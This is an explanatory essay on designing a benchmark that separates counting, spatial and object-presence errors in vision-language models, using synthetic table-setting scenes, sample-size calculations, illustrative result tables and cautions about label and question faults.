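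Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measure whether a model gets easy questions right every time. They wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts, and 18 models answered each prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four from c. One mistake in six reduces this to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the score for the family.

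The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 answers to be right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), so the errors must be concentrated in particular prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers, and the other three produced 11 in total. With only one picture per condition, a researcher could easily mistake a peculiarity of that picture for an effect of the condition.

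Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including 31% that misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% that miscounted. More reasoning raised the stricter score by an average of 13.1 points on spatial prompts but only 1.9 on counting. Some of the spatial prompts describe a scene in words, and reasoning generally helped more with text than with images, so this difference may not mean that the causes are separate.

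### One set of scenes for three questions

A better test would ask about counts, positions and objects in the same pictures, chosen so that expectation could mislead a model on each question. Tables set for a meal work well. A program could draw them with a fork on one side of each plate and a spoon on the other, and give one plate a red rim. In separate conversations, the model would answer how many forks there are, which side of the red-rimmed plate its fork is on, and whether a certain object is on the table.

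The program varies three features of the scene:

| Feature | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Set size | Three places | Nine places |
| Feature overlap | Each kind of object has its own handle colour | All handles have the same colour |
| Agreement with expectation | One fork per plate, fork on the left, a knife but no screwdriver | One fork too many or too few, fork on the right, a screwdriver but no knife |

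Cutlery with matching handles could cause errors on counting, spatial and object questions. A model that confuses spoons with forks may count too many forks, or it may put the fork on the wrong side because the spoon lies opposite it. It may also mistake a spoon for a knife. *H-POPE* (2024) creates similar confusion with its questions, which ask whether an object has an attribute that belongs to something else in the image.

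The program should choose the number of forks, the side and the extra object independently. Otherwise, a screwdriver would always come with an unusual number of forks. Asking about both the knife and the screwdriver makes "yes" and "no" correct equally often in both usual and unusual scenes, so researchers can separate sensitivity from criterion.

Each question needs an open version and a yes/no version. For counting, these could be "How many forks are there?" and "Are there eight forks?" For presence, the open version asks for a list of everything on the table. An error that occurs only in the yes/no version suggests that the model favours one answer. If a model rejects every wrong number but can't supply the right one, it may have trouble producing the number, although rejecting a number may also require less precision. The two versions can give conflicting results. In Li's captioning test,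 MiniGPT-4 mentioned 1,034 objects, but it answered "yes" to only 961 of them when asked directly.

Two controls without pictures help to locate the error. In the first, the model receives a written list of every object with its colour and coordinates. The list must describe the same tables as the pictures, so that the numbers match. If the model still miscounts the forks, vision can't be the only problem. In the second, the model receives only the information that a table is set for nine people and has to guess how many forks are on it and where they lie. These guesses show its default answers, which researchers would otherwise have to assume.

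Each scene should also come in several variants, with a different tablecloth, camera angle or wording, and the model should answer each variant several times. Among Kelly's models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from prompts that a model never got right, and the rest from prompts it got right only sometimes. If a model answers nine forks on every try, the answer probably has a stable cause, whereas a model that alternates between eight and nine may have evidence that barely favours either number.

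For every count, researchers should record the model's answer minus the true number, and list refusals separately. They can then test whether expectation causes the errors by showing the model tables with one fork missing and tables with one extra. If it does, the model should tend to answer with the number of places, which gives an error of +1 when a fork is missing and −1 when there is an extra one.

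### How many scenes the test needs

Suppose that matching handles lower a model's accuracy from 70% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive when there is none, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353 independent scenes.

Three features with two versions each make eight kinds of scene, so the test needs 8 × 353 = 2,824 scenes. Asking three questions about each scene, in two formats, produces 16,944 answers from each model before any repeats.

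Variants of one scene aren't independent, so they add less information than new scenes. If the results of m variants have a correlation of ρ, the number of pictures must grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Kelly and colleagues found that, for the 12 best models, correlations within their families of four were 0.09 to 0.20. With correlations in that range, each condition would need about 450 to 565 pictures instead of 353. Asking about the same picture again measures how consistent a model is but doesn't replace a new scene.

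Drawing each table twice, once with matching handles and once without, greatly reduces the sample size needed. Suppose the change turns 15% of answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The variance of the difference is then 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, and the test needs 7.84 × 0.19 / 0.01 ≈ 149 pairs.

Evidence of separate causes requires more scenes, because researchers have to compare two changes. If matching handles lower counting from 70% to 60% but leave position at 70%, the uncertainty in all four accuracies matters:

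n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 682

This assumes that the four sets of answers are independent. Using the same tables throughout would usually reduce the number, and a pilot study could estimate by how much.

### Which results would favour which explanation

The accuracies below are invented. Each entry shows how accuracy changes when one feature of the scene switches from its easier to its harder version.

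| Explanation favoured | Change | Counting | Position | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | More places | 80% → 55% | 80% → 79% | 80% → 78% |
| | Matching handles | 80% → 78% | 80% → 58% | 80% → 79% |
| | Against expectation | 80% → 79% | 80% → 77% | 80% → 52% |
| Common cause | More places | 80% → 66% | 80% → 64% | 80% → 67% |
| | Matching handles | 80% → 71% | 80% → 70% | 80% → 69% |
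| | Against expectation | 80% → 60% | 80% → 62% | 80% → 59% |
| Mere difficulty | More places | 80% → 55% | 92% → 85% | 97% → 95% |
| | Matching handles | 80% → 66% | 92% → 88% | 97% → 96% |
| | Against expectation | 80% → 60% | 92% → 87% | 97% → 96% |

In the results for separate causes, each change mainly harms a different question. More places hurt counting far more than matching handles do, and the reverse is true for position. No single resource that helps with both questions could produce this pattern.

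If the errors have a common cause, every change would harm all three questions by similar amounts. Because the questions are about the same scenes, researchers can also check whether the errors occur together. If the model is 80% accurate on both counting and position, independent errors would occur together in 4% of scenes. If they occurred together in 12%, that would suggest that something in those scenes disrupts both answers, although it might only be that the forks are hard to see. If the model makes the same errors with the written lists, the common cause isn't visual. If the errors occur together only in the yes/no versions, the cause may be a tendency to answer "yes".

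The results for mere difficulty could come from a single resource that counting needs most, even though they look like a special weakness in counting. Counting started lower than the other two questions, and the three changes have the same order of severity for every question, apart from a tie for presence. To test this explanation, researchers could move the forks closer to the middle of their plates and make the knives smaller until all three questions start at 80%. The new results should then look more like one of the other two patterns.

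Real results will probably be mixed. For example, giving the forks and spoons matching handles might lower accuracy on counting and position but not on presence. In that case, failure to distinguish forks from spoons might cause some of the counting and position errors, while object errors have a different cause. The test would not show which part of the model was responsible, so identifying it would require ablation or activation patching on the scenes where the errors occur.

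### Faults in the test that look like faults in the model

Many apparent errors come from the questions or the labels. In a pilot for *HumanSightBench*, annotators found that underspecified questions explained many failures they had first attributed to perception. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families of prompts that people could solve and discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. When Li and colleagues replaced human labels with those of an automatic tool on the hardest POPE questions, MiniGPT-4's F1 fell from 71% to 63%. A program that draws the tables can record how many forks it placed, but a glass may hide one, so people should still answer a sample of the questions.

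Traces of editing are another risk, as with Vo's five-legged animals. Drawing every scene from scratch avoids them. For photographs, an editor that removes a fork from each unusual table could also remove one from each usual table and put it back, so that both versions contain traces. A version with photographs is worth making because some faults cause many errors with drawn shapes but few with photographs.

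Scores near the top or bottom of the scale can hide an effect. Harder scenes may greatly reduce a model's margin for error but only lower its accuracy from 98% to 96%. On MIOH's counting questions, most models scored too close to the bottom. Researchers should therefore use a pilot to choose the numbers of places separately for weak and strong models, aiming for accuracies between about 60% and 85%.

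A model's written reasoning also may not show what caused its error. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which models went wrong while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A language model labeled the causes by reading the responses. A second language model chose the same cause 84% of the time, but two models can agree on a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the tested model reached its answer.
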